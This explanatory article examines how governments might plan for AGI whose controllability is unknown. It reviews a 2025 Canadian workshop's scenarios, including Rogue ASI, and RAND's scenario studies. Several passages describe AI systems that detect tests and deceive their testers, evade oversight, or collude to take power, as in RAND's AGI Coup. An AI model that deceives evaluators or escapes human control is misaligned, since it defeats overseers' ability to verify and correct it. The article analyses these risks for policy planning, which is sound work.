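# National security scenarios for AI: what governments might do if AGI is possible but not known to be controllable

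## The scenario and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human experts in most or all cognitive work. Security planners have begun to ask what a head of government should do if a domestic company or a rival state could build AGI, but the government's own experts could not say whether it would stay under human control. Letting the work continue risks an irreversible loss. Stopping it at home may give a less careful rival the lead, and it gives up the medical advances, economic growth and military strength that a controllable AGI might have brought.

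No government has faced that decision in full, but Canada's has rehearsed parts of it. In March 2025, its Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop on AI futures with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. The workshop's report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, urges governments to prepare for a range of outcomes that includes AGI within five years. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments would face the decision.

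### AGI, superintelligence and training compute

Most definitions of AGI compare it with human experts, but they differ on how much human work it must cover. Cass-Beggs and da Mota require human-level proficiency in "most or all" relevant cognitive capabilities, and picture a virtual worker with expert skill at any task a person can do in front of a computer. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires only a wide range of tasks, and warns that no one really knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible. The difference between "most" and "all" matters because AI abilities are uneven. A system might outdo specialists in programming and chemistry but be unable to learn from a week on the job. That system would not be AGI under a strict definition, but it could still be hard to control, so a government that waits for a system to meet the strict definition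 may wait too long.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that vastly exceeds humans in most or all cognitive work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it in nearly the same words. Cass-Beggs and da Mota admit that "vastly" is vague, but they picture a system that eventually becomes more capable than all humans combined.

ASI may follow soon after AGI because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the scientists and engineers who build AI. Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* explains that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that the model's owner can then run many copies in parallel. If each copy is as good as a laboratory's best researchers, the laboratory has gained the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of them.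 According to the paper, some experts expect the step from AGI to ASI to take between a few months and a few years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat AGI as such a brief stage that they leave it out of their main scenarios, though they also describe a future in which automation speeds up research while the remaining obstacles get harder. The faster the step from AGI to ASI, the less time anyone would have to study an AGI before something much stronger replaced it.

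Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments are interested in this figure because large training runs need chips and electricity, which outsiders may be able to count. Training compute is only a rough measure of ability, because better algorithms or more computation when the model is used can make a system more capable without a larger training run. Drafters of legal limits on AI development still have to pick numbers, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty,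 offers many of its thresholds only as guesses.

### Being controllable and being known to be controllable

An AI system is controllable if its operators can reliably direct it, correct it and shut it down. Operators can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, the operators of a present-day chatbot can easily switch it off, but they cannot fully predict what it will do because they largely don't understand its internal workings. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them.

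Whether a system is controllable is a separate question from whether anyone has enough evidence to know that it is, though writers on the subject often merge the two. Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort possible futures by high and low controllability. They discuss knowledge mainly in a footnote, which says that control methods might work for some time before people could be confident in them. A system counts as known to be controllable only when the evidence would satisfy a cautious outside decision-maker. The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways.

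| | The evidence settles the question | The evidence does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is controllable** | Known to be controllable. The government can turn to other risks, such as misuse. | Controllable but unproven. The system passes its tests and its operators are right to trust it, but they cannot show that they are right. |
| **The system is uncontrollable** | Known to be uncontrollable. Failures have come to light and the case for stopping is plain. | Uncontrollable but undetected. The system passes its tests and its operators are wrong to trust it. |

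In either case in the right-hand column, a government would see the same things: a system that has done what its operators asked, a confident developer, and independent experts who disagree. Further tests help only if an uncontrollable system is more likely to fail them than a controllable one. Testers will often catch a weak system that misbehaves, but a system that recognises a test and can deceive its testers may behave well until the test is over. Researchers have observed deceptive behaviour in current models.

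Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little a passed test may be worth:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance that a controllable system passes ÷ chance that an uncontrollable system passes)

To take invented figures, suppose an official thinks an AI system is as likely to be controllable as not, and a controllable system would pass a test 95 percent of the time. If an uncontrollable system would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the official's confidence that the system is controllable to about 90 percent. If an uncontrollable system would pass 90 percent of the time, because it can tell when people are testing it, a pass raises that confidence only to about 51 percent. Running more tests of the same sort would not fix this, since a system that detects one will probably detect the next. *Assessing the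 Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) advises policymakers to treat its assessment as a baseline for monitoring, not as an upper limit on the risk.

Since the government cannot tell the two cases apart, it has to adopt one policy for both. A halt wastes a useful technology in the first case and may prevent a catastrophe in the second. The government needs evidence to distinguish them, and gathering it takes time. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-led project, relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It says that watertight safety cases for much more powerful models will need scientific breakthroughs, so following its protocols would in effect delay AGI. It recommends that the project accept the delay, although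 a rival that follows no such protocols would not have to wait.

The wait might also never end. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that a lesser intelligence may be unable to reliably control a vastly superior one. If he is right, no ASI can ever belong in the table's first cell, and a rule that requires proof of control would amount to a permanent ban on ASI.

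### What the scenario leaves out

Discussions of AGI and national security often mix this decision with problems that need other remedies. One is the emergency after control is lost, when an ASI is pursuing its own goals and people are trying to contain it by isolating data centres or shutting down parts of the internet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that by then it would most likely be too late, and that prevention is far safer. The decision described here comes earlier, while a government can still refuse.

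Misuse is a different danger because it works best with an obedient system. A terrorist who wants help designing a pathogen needs an AI that follows instructions, so making the AI more controllable would not stop the terrorist. Misuse is also the danger officials name first. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026, and 72 percent placed misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from AI. A government that thinks mainly about misuse has a reason to build AGI first and guard it. The Aspen Strategy Group paper warns against addressing one threat at the expense of another, because racing to reach AGI before adversaries do could greatly increase the risk of a system that nobody controls.

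People may also hand over decisions gradually to systems that each work as intended. Firms and ministries that automate faster outcompete those that do not, until human judgement has little influence on the economy or politics. This can happen without any machine disobeying, so a test of obedience would not reveal it. Some writers also call this a loss of control, which makes survey results hard to interpret. The practitioners surveyed gave a median estimate of 33 percent for the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Several of them described loss of control in their comments as a slow erosion of oversight, so the median cannot be treated as the odds of a rogue machine. They were also a convenience sample, recruited through professional networks and based entirely in the United States.

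### What "feasible" means when companies hold the evidence

For a government's purposes, AGI is feasible when at least one developer has the methods, chips and staff to build it, or could assemble them within the government's planning period. A government that waited for a finished system would decide too late, but the possibility of AGI in principle is no reason to act this decade.

Companies hold most of the evidence because they know how their unreleased models perform and what they plan to train next, while officials mostly learn what the companies choose to tell them. In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, practitioners complained that the American government has no independent capacity to test and verify AI systems, and some accused companies of manipulating the definition of AGI to create hype for investment. The practitioners were split on whether reliable warning signs would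 precede AGI, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota likewise advise caution about company claims, though they add that similar dates are plausible according to whistleblowers, prediction markets and independent experts. These sources are only partly a separate check, because they also depend on what companies release. Company leaders may also choose their words to influence their audience. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

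The recent record suggests that such exaggeration has been mild. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with a strong record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. But 18 months is a short period, and accurate forecasts about the next model don't establish that forecasts about AGI will be accurate. The forecasts also concerned what AI can do, and a company that is honest about its system's capabilities may still overrate its ability to control the system. An inflated claim about control is worse for a government than one about capability, because it may lead the government to approve a system it should have stopped,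 rather than to prepare too early.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a possible future, not necessarily the likeliest one, so that people can test their plans against it. A forecast estimates how likely something is or when it will happen, and events can prove it wrong. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* presents its scenarios as plausible trajectories to help policymakers with present decisions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes its stories as "not necessarily our mainline predictions". Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme cases because, they argue, planners neglect them. The number of disasters in such a collection is therefore not evidence of how likely disaster is.

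The argument for planning around an unlikely scenario depends on the size of the loss. Cass-Beggs and da Mota hold that even a five percent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. Preparation is worth its cost C if p × r × L > C, where p is the chance of the event, L is the loss it would bring, and r is the share of that loss that preparation would avert. If p is five percent and r is ten percent, a government should be willing to spend up to half a percent of the loss. Chorev and Predd (2025) add in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises, as the attacks of September 11 showed.

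The weak term in the formula is r, because nobody knows how much any preparation would help against a system more capable than its makers. The same reasoning would justify spending on many other remote catastrophes, and budgets are finite. Some of the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed reject AGI altogether as a concept for making policy. That objection has some force against plans that depend on when AGI arrives, but less against plans for a system that its operators cannot control, since those plans apply whether or not the system is called AGI.

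The value of p has to come from forecasts, which range from 2027 to 2050, though a minority of researchers say that AGI is already here. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI for 2027 but, as Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) points out, doesn't define it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts a narrower milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The American practitioners' median was 2032, for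 AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. LEAP, an expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a median of 2050. Lee reports that the panel defined AGI as AI that surpasses top-tenth experts in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the outlet Cybernews, 22.3 percent said that AGI exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the poll's definition as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

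Some of that spread comes from differing definitions. LEAP's condition on cost, for instance, suits a forecast about the labour market, but a government worried about control can ignore it, since a system too expensive to replace office workers could still escape its operators.

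## The scenario workshop held with the Canadian government

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office to rehearse what officials would do about AGI, given that they cannot know when it will arrive. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of the AI industry. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Privy Council Office had already warned, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), of unexpected leaps in capability that would lead to "moments of strategic surprise".

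The participants received a background paper in advance, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota later adapted it into the main part of their report. An appendix summarises what the participants said. The scenarios therefore came from the organisers, and the discussion shows how a small group of experts reacted to them.

### Thirty combinations and five scenarios

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. They describe five paths that AI capabilities could take by 2030:

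- Stall: AI is barely better than today.
- Plateau: AI improves, but progress then slows because a few key abilities prove hard to build.
- Fast: AI improves steadily and is on course to overtake human experts, but has not yet done so.
- Accelerating: AI reaches AGI.
- Exponential: AI reaches ASI.

In the scenarios, controllability is either high or low, the two extremes of a wide range. The frontier may have many developers (ten or more companies, for example), two (one American and one Chinese), or a single developer with an unassailable lead. The five scenarios were chosen from the 30 possible combinations of five paths, two levels of controllability and three numbers of developers.

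| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Do people control it? | Developers at the frontier | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Yes | Many | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Below AGI and still improving | Mostly | Many | Misuse, accidents, gradual loss of human influence, a sudden jump to AGI |
| Hypercompetition | ASI | Yes | Two or more | War between the powers that own ASIs |
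| Hyperpower | ASI | Yes | One | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | No | One or more | Human extinction or disempowerment |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota assumed that people would control systems weaker than AGI, partly because control seems easier at that level and partly because reliable systems spread further, which creates more opportunities for misuse. They think human control of ASI is highly unlikely by 2030, but they included two scenarios with a controllable ASI because some companies and policymakers are counting on being able to control it. As a result, control fails outright in only one of the five scenarios, and the system that escapes is already an ASI.

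### Where AGI of unknown controllability falls

Three of the 30 combinations involve uncontrollable AGI, one for each number of developers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose none of them because they left out AGI altogether. Even those three would not quite describe a government that could allow AGI but didn't know whether anyone could control it. Each combination specifies whether people can control the system, but this government would have to plan for both possibilities.

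It falls between the Precarious Precipice and Rogue ASI scenarios. In Precarious Precipice, AI is one scientific advance away from AGI, and experts disagree about whether progress is slowing or speeding up. The group discussing it described AGI as "always one innovation away". Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments in this scenario monitor AI research and develop the means to slow or pause it, but the scenario ends before anyone has to use them. Rogue ASI begins after the decision has gone wrong. Some careful companies kept their systems contained, but more reckless competitors overtook them and built an ASI that nobody could control.

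### Whether AGI would be a brief stage

Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out AGI because they expect many copies of it, working in parallel, to produce ASI soon afterwards. That is plausible, but it depends on how quickly the remaining research problems get harder.

Suppose each new generation of AI makes research *s* times faster, and the next generation takes *h* times as much research to build. Each generation then takes *h/s* times as long to build as the one before. As an invented example, say the first generation takes 12 months and *s* is 2. If *h* is 1.5, the next two take nine months and just under seven, and even an endless series would finish within four years. If *h* is 2.5, the next two take 15 months and almost 19, so progress slows even though AI is doing the research. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't estimate either number.

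Precarious Precipice assumes that harder problems hold back automated research before AGI. There is reason to expect this to change once AGI arrives, because a system that can do every research task no longer has to wait for human researchers. But it would still have to wait for chips, electricity and the results of experiments. Participants who discussed an American ASI similarly said that supply chains, energy needs and costs would limit even that system.

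The claim that AI would rush past the human level also holds only "short of policy action to the contrary", and the workshop was meant to explore such action. If the AGI stage would last only a few months, governments would need to stop development before anyone built AGI. If it would last several years, they might allow AGI under guard, study it, and forbid only the step to ASI. By leaving out AGI, the workshop missed the stage at which governments would have to choose between these policies.

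### The policy-imposed plateau

The response that best fits a government in this position is a coordinated global ban on AGI and ASI, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider in two footnotes to Precarious Precipice. In the main version of that scenario, technical obstacles keep AI below AGI. In the footnotes, governments keep it there through the ban. They might do so if they concluded that AGI was too dangerous to permit without assurances about control and security, even if no one had proved that it was uncontrollable.

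A plateau of this kind would preserve many of AI's benefits. In Precarious Precipice, systems below AGI already bring very high economic growth and rapid advances in health care and energy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think an imposed plateau would be hard to maintain but could be highly prosperous and much less precarious than a natural one, which could end with the next discovery.

An imposed plateau is more vulnerable to cheating than a natural one. A government gains little by ignoring the rules when nobody knows how to build AGI, but on an imposed plateau several developers may know how, and cheaper chips and better methods would make cheating easier every year. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that the restrictions would have to apply universally, but they don't explain in the footnotes how governments would achieve that. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and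 colleagues had earlier proposed a treaty to accelerate international cooperation on AI.

The plateau would also leave the other dangers of Precarious Precipice in place. Criminals and hostile states would still have powerful tools, and companies and armies would still be under pressure to automate faster than their rivals. A country would fall behind if it automated too little, but automating too much could make it dependent on systems that its people no longer understood.

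Governments would need to agree on where the plateau begins. In their main recommendations, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want to prevent anyone from developing AGI, "appropriately defined", or ASI, but their specific policy for avoiding Rogue ASI covers only ASI. In February 2026, according to Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Cass-Beggs again spoke of holding back superintelligence until people could be sure of controlling it. If AGI really is short-lived, governments that banned only ASI would have very little time to enforce the ban once AGI existed.

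They would also need to agree on when the plateau ends. The main recommendations would allow development once "a legitimate and qualified" process had found the global risk tolerable, while the policy for Rogue ASI calls for sufficient evidence that people can control or align the system. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that scientists estimate the risks and benefits, and that a political process involving citizens determine what society will accept. The two tests could then give different results if, for example, a public eager for new medicines accepted an AGI that scientists could not show to be controllable.

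Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 uses "Super Intelligence" to mean everything that "artificial intelligence" already covers. A term that applies to every AI system cannot mark the point at which governments should apply stricter rules.

### "No regrets" policies and "necessary bets"

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their proposals into two groups. One is "no regrets" policies, which would probably help in most or all of the scenarios. These include protecting whistleblowers, monitoring AI incidents, defending computer networks, and storing essential knowledge in forms that would survive an internet shutdown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025 where officials and experts looked for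 American policies of the same kind.

"Necessary bets" are policies that governments would probably need to prevent the worst outcome of a scenario. The most important one for Rogue ASI is the ability to prevent anyone in the world from creating ASI until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may have to implement both the "no regrets" policies and the bets as soon as possible, rather than keeping the bets in reserve as planners normally would, because AI could advance too suddenly for them to wait. Simulation games in Europe support this argument. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that international negotiations were too slow once a crisis had begun.

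But governments cannot place every bet at once, because some of them conflict. The policies for AI Stall include removing regulations to speed up AI adoption, while those for Precarious Precipice include international limits on how much of society to automate. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also call the costs of acting now "relatively modest", which is reasonable for archives and whistleblower laws but less convincing for a long global halt that could delay cures and economic growth for everyone. The bet against Rogue ASI avoids part of this problem because governments would develop the ability to stop ASI and could decide later whether to use it.

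A five percent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would support preparation of this sort, but it wouldn't show that a halt is justified. The five percent is a supposition, not an estimate. In CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to putting numbers on the risk of extinction and calls such figures a "gut vibe check". His objection barely weakens the case for planning, which would hold if the chance of AGI were three percent or 20. It matters more for a halt, because the case for one also depends on how likely AGI is to escape control.

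Call that chance *q*. Let *L* be the loss if AGI escapes control and *B* the benefit if it does not. If a halt would reliably prevent AGI, it is worthwhile when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *B*

A halt is worthwhile once *q* exceeds about one percent if the loss would be 100 times as large as the benefit, or about nine percent if it would be ten times as large. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *q*, and people who value future generations differently will disagree about the size of *L*. A temporary halt is easier to justify than this calculation suggests, because it only delays the benefits.

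Planning is also less useful to a country that cannot act on its plans. At a later meeting in Ottawa, an AI policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development. The adviser therefore wanted a coalition of middle powers, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Cass-Beggs and da Mota likewise advise governments outside the United States and China to prepare agreements that the leading AI powers could join later. Canada could still benefit from its own emergency plans, even though it could do little alone to prevent the emergency.

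### What the Rogue ASI group proposed

The participants who discussed Rogue ASI expected events to move much faster than officials could make decisions. They named human extinction, enslavement and disempowerment as the greatest risks. Many doubted that even extensive planning would work, because people might be unable to imagine what an ASI would do.

The participants considered countermeasures that included worldwide electromagnetic pulse attacks, which would destroy electronics, and a "neo-Luddite revolution" against machines. They acknowledged that such measures would cause mass starvation and the collapse of society. Several participants preferred to adapt Cold War plans for surviving a nuclear war, with stockpiles, citizen defence brigades and essential systems that work without computers. Some suggested talking to the ASI to find out what it wanted, or negotiating with it.

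The group also called for research on control and alignment, but it gave the highest priority to international agreements that would prevent anyone from building a rogue ASI. Its proposals included outside audits, "kill switches" for AI agents, limits on what developers may train AI to do, and monitoring that would continue during a war. Several participants suggested using weaker AI systems to check compliance, so that rival countries would not have to rely on each other's cooperation. Both sides would still have to trust that the weaker systems were reliable.

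The group concluded that no benefit of advanced AI could justify risking humanity's future on an uncontrolled ASI, although geopolitical competition might drive development anyway. This is weaker support for a halt than it may seem, because the participants knew from the scenario that the ASI was uncontrollable. They didn't have to decide what to do about a system that had passed its tests and might be safe.

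### American and Chinese control of ASI

Participants judged a single controllable ASI very differently depending on which country had it. Those who discussed an American ASI debated its benefits at length. Some thought it might solve every problem, while others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will, which an ASI would not necessarily create. Several thought the main risk was nuclear war, because a rival might attack before the American lead grew too large, and some feared a military coup inside the United States.

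No participant identified any benefits of a Chinese ASI. Some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and some said it would mean the end of the world. They feared a third world war, the annihilation of Taiwan and total surveillance. Several explained the difference by saying the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some suggested hoping to be "on their good side" when the Americans developed ASI.

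The contrast may be partly because participants in the American discussion expected a company's chief executive to have ultimate control, while those in the Chinese discussion talked about an authoritarian state. The appendix covers seven discussions, so if each participant joined only one, the groups averaged about four people. One or two strong personalities could have heavily influenced either discussion.

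These judgements also assume that the owner can control the ASI. If nobody can, it hardly matters whether an American or a Chinese company built it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that in the case of a rogue ASI, "the AI *is* the enemy". Yet a government that fears a Chinese ASI but would tolerate an American one may demand less evidence of control from the American developer. Trust in the United States may also have weakened since the workshop. BetaKit reported that a speaker at the later Ottawa meeting said people working at American AI companies worried that their own government was not "a reliable, good-faith actor".

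### Tyranny and the difficulty of a halt

In the closing session, a participant said that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people held ASI. The summary of the discussions also particularly emphasizes distributing control of advanced AI. If several companies or countries have comparable systems, none can easily dominate the rest.

But wider distribution makes a halt harder, because a halt works only if every capable developer stops. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list several things that would bring more developers to the frontier, including antitrust policy, easy access to chips, and the open release of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. If each developer independently has a 95 percent chance of obeying a halt, the chance that all of them obey is about 90 percent with two developers and about 60 percent with ten. In Precarious Precipice the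 problem could be worse, because companies and states worldwide would have specialised AI agents that they might be able to upgrade to AGI with little extra work.

Tyranny requires an ASI that obeys its owner, so spreading control protects people only if the systems are controllable. If they aren't, having more developers creates more chances for one to lose control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat one rogue ASI and several as a single scenario because they think the results for humanity would be much the same. A government that doesn't know whether AGI is controllable therefore has reason to fear both concentrating control over it and spreading that control.

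In another footnote, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that rival military powers could reduce the conflict by placing ASI under a joint international organisation, with each power threatening to retaliate if another tried to seize it. This would limit the number of ASI projects without giving any one country sole authority over them. It would be very difficult to set up, because the powers would have to give up or merge their own projects. Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that a small faction might also capture the organisation. Joint ownership would not make an uncontrollable system any safer either.

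The same conflict came up in public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the American government to loosen antitrust rules so that AI companies could work together on safety. According to CityNews, Gomez called the request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with those companies, but a coordinated slowdown could indeed protect the firms already ahead.

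### What a one-day workshop can show

The workshop shows which dangers and remedies a group of informed people thought of when they took AGI and ASI seriously for a day, but not whether the remedies would work. The organisers chose the participants and wrote the scenarios, and the appendix often attributes a view to "some" or "many" people without giving numbers. RAND has repeated its exercises, which makes it easier to tell whether a reaction is common or specific to one meeting. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of one scenario, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, on ten runs of another with 119 participants.

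Concern about catastrophe seems to extend well beyond the people at the Ottawa workshop. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Tkeshelashvili et al., Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) surveyed American practitioners and found that most thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or exceeded what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Respondents were not asked to judge the CIGI scenarios, so the survey cannot confirm the workshop's more specific conclusions.

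The recommendations are not Canadian government policy. Participants could comment on a draft, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota state that the final report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of every participant or their organisations. Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 did not address security and military questions, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* (2026). The country's new national security strategy lists frontier AI as a challenge, alongside climate change and pandemics, but BetaKit's *Canada's new national security strategy puts tech front and centre* describes the document as a broad summary without detailed guidance. Canada has also proposed an international board to test AI models before their release. Its AI minister called the need urgent in December 2026 but did not confirm that the board would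 be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe their findings as preliminary and call for more detailed scenario planning. CIGI does not appear to have held another exercise on AGI that is not known to be controllable.

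## How other scenario studies treat AGI that may not be controllable

Cass-Beggs and da Mota decided in advance whether people could control the AI in each of their scenarios. Most other scenario writers vary something else, such as who builds AGI, how fast AI improves or what governments do about it. They make an assumption about control that the reader often has to infer.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures that differ in how many actors build AGI and who gains power from it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. *The future of AI*, from the European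 think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios with two endings each. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four speeds of AI progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story with two endings. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) examines what countries would do without an agreement to prevent dangerous AI.

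| Study | What varies | Is controllability a variable? | What governments do | When a halt comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | Number of AGI developers, and who gains power | No, but AI escapes control in one scenario | Compete, form alliances, sign a treaty or risk war | After an accident, or through conflict |
| Barnett and Scher | Government response | No, they expect loss of control by default | Prepare a halt, race, stand back or threaten sabotage | Before or after a warning |
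| CFG | Speed of progress, and number of leading developers | No | In one ending, ban the open release of powerful models | That ban follows a wave of cyberattacks |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Speed of progress | No | The scenarios concern technical progress | Not applicable |
| Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues | One decision about a suspect AI system | No, the system is untrustworthy in both endings | Race on or slow down | A short slowdown comes before any disaster |
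| Amadori and colleagues | Speed of progress | No, but loss of control is a possible outcome | Race, attack a rival or depend on a stronger power | Never by agreement |

### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list the assumptions behind a plan and look for signs that one of them is failing. They assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. The eight final scenarios pair two kinds of development, by several actors or by one, with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives.

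The scenarios make different assumptions about whether AGI can be controlled. In the two that favour the United States, developers make AGI reliable, which Pavel and colleagues call "a significant assumption" when they discuss a coalition of democracies. In Cold War 2, the United States and China both build AGI, and their rivalry makes cooperation on safety difficult. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap to build, so cautious developers cannot stop reckless ones from going on to superintelligence, and dangerous systems malfunction. The AGI Coup is the only scenario in which AI systems take power for themselves.

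The AGI Coup assumes that capable AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests, that human supervisors and technical safeguards fail to stop them, that the systems cooperate with one another, and that together they can overpower governments. Pavel and colleagues offer some evidence for the first three assumptions. Researchers have seen AI systems learn unintended goals, people tend to defer to a machine when a decision is urgent or hard to check, and early experiments suggest that language models might collude. Pavel and colleagues say the fourth is difficult to assess.

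If each assumption had a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about six percent. That figure is hypothetical and covers only one route to that result. Pavel and colleagues add that people might voluntarily give AGI authority because it is more efficient, and misaligned systems could then gain influence without any conspiracy.

In The AGI Coup, no government gets a clear chance to refuse. Companies and armies that adopt AI cautiously fall behind those that hurry. Some people eventually notice that the systems are misbehaving, but by then society depends on them too heavily to turn them off. The scenario shows planners the danger of haste but does not help them rehearse the decision they would face before control was lost.

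### The Corked Bottle and the conflict over Taiwan

The Corked Bottle is closer to the situation of a government that doubts whether AGI is controllable. In the scenario, a serious AI accident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure, alarms the world. Governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and allows international monitoring of data centres, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 led to inspections of nuclear sites. The United States and China both sign but continue to fund powerful AI outside the rules. Monitoring is patchy, so each looks for indirect signs that the other is cheating, such as scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth. Neither can adequately test whether its own military AI is safe.

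RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter, summarizes this scenario as one in which the world halts AGI development, but in the full scenario the treaty only slows the two leading powers. Both have good reason to comply because they fear accidents with their own systems, but they cheat because they fear each other more. Uncertainty about control makes cheating possible, because a government that thinks AGI might be controllable can hope to win by building it in secret. A government that was sure AGI would escape would gain nothing by doing so.

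Pavel and colleagues assume that the accident happens early enough for governments to act, that AGI remains so expensive that governments have only a few developers to restrict, and that the accident leads to a treaty. Governments might instead repair the damaged system, punish the company responsible and carry on.

The interviewees received an earlier, one-line version of the scenario, in which there was no accident and development stopped because people thought the risks were too great. Pavel and colleagues revised their scenarios after the interviews but don't explain this change. One possible reason is that many interviewees doubted that international governance was feasible, given rival national interests and the pace of the technology. They may have found it implausible that development would stop without an accident.

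The other scenario in which AGI never arrives is Mushroom Cloud Computing. China sees the American lead in AI growing while export controls deny it advanced chips. It fears falling behind permanently, so it considers drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Pavel and colleagues compare its position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor. Concern about control plays no part in halting AGI development here, and such a conflict could begin even if AGI were perfectly controllable. Even inaccurate beliefs about what AGI could do might be enough to start one.

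### MIRI's case for a halt

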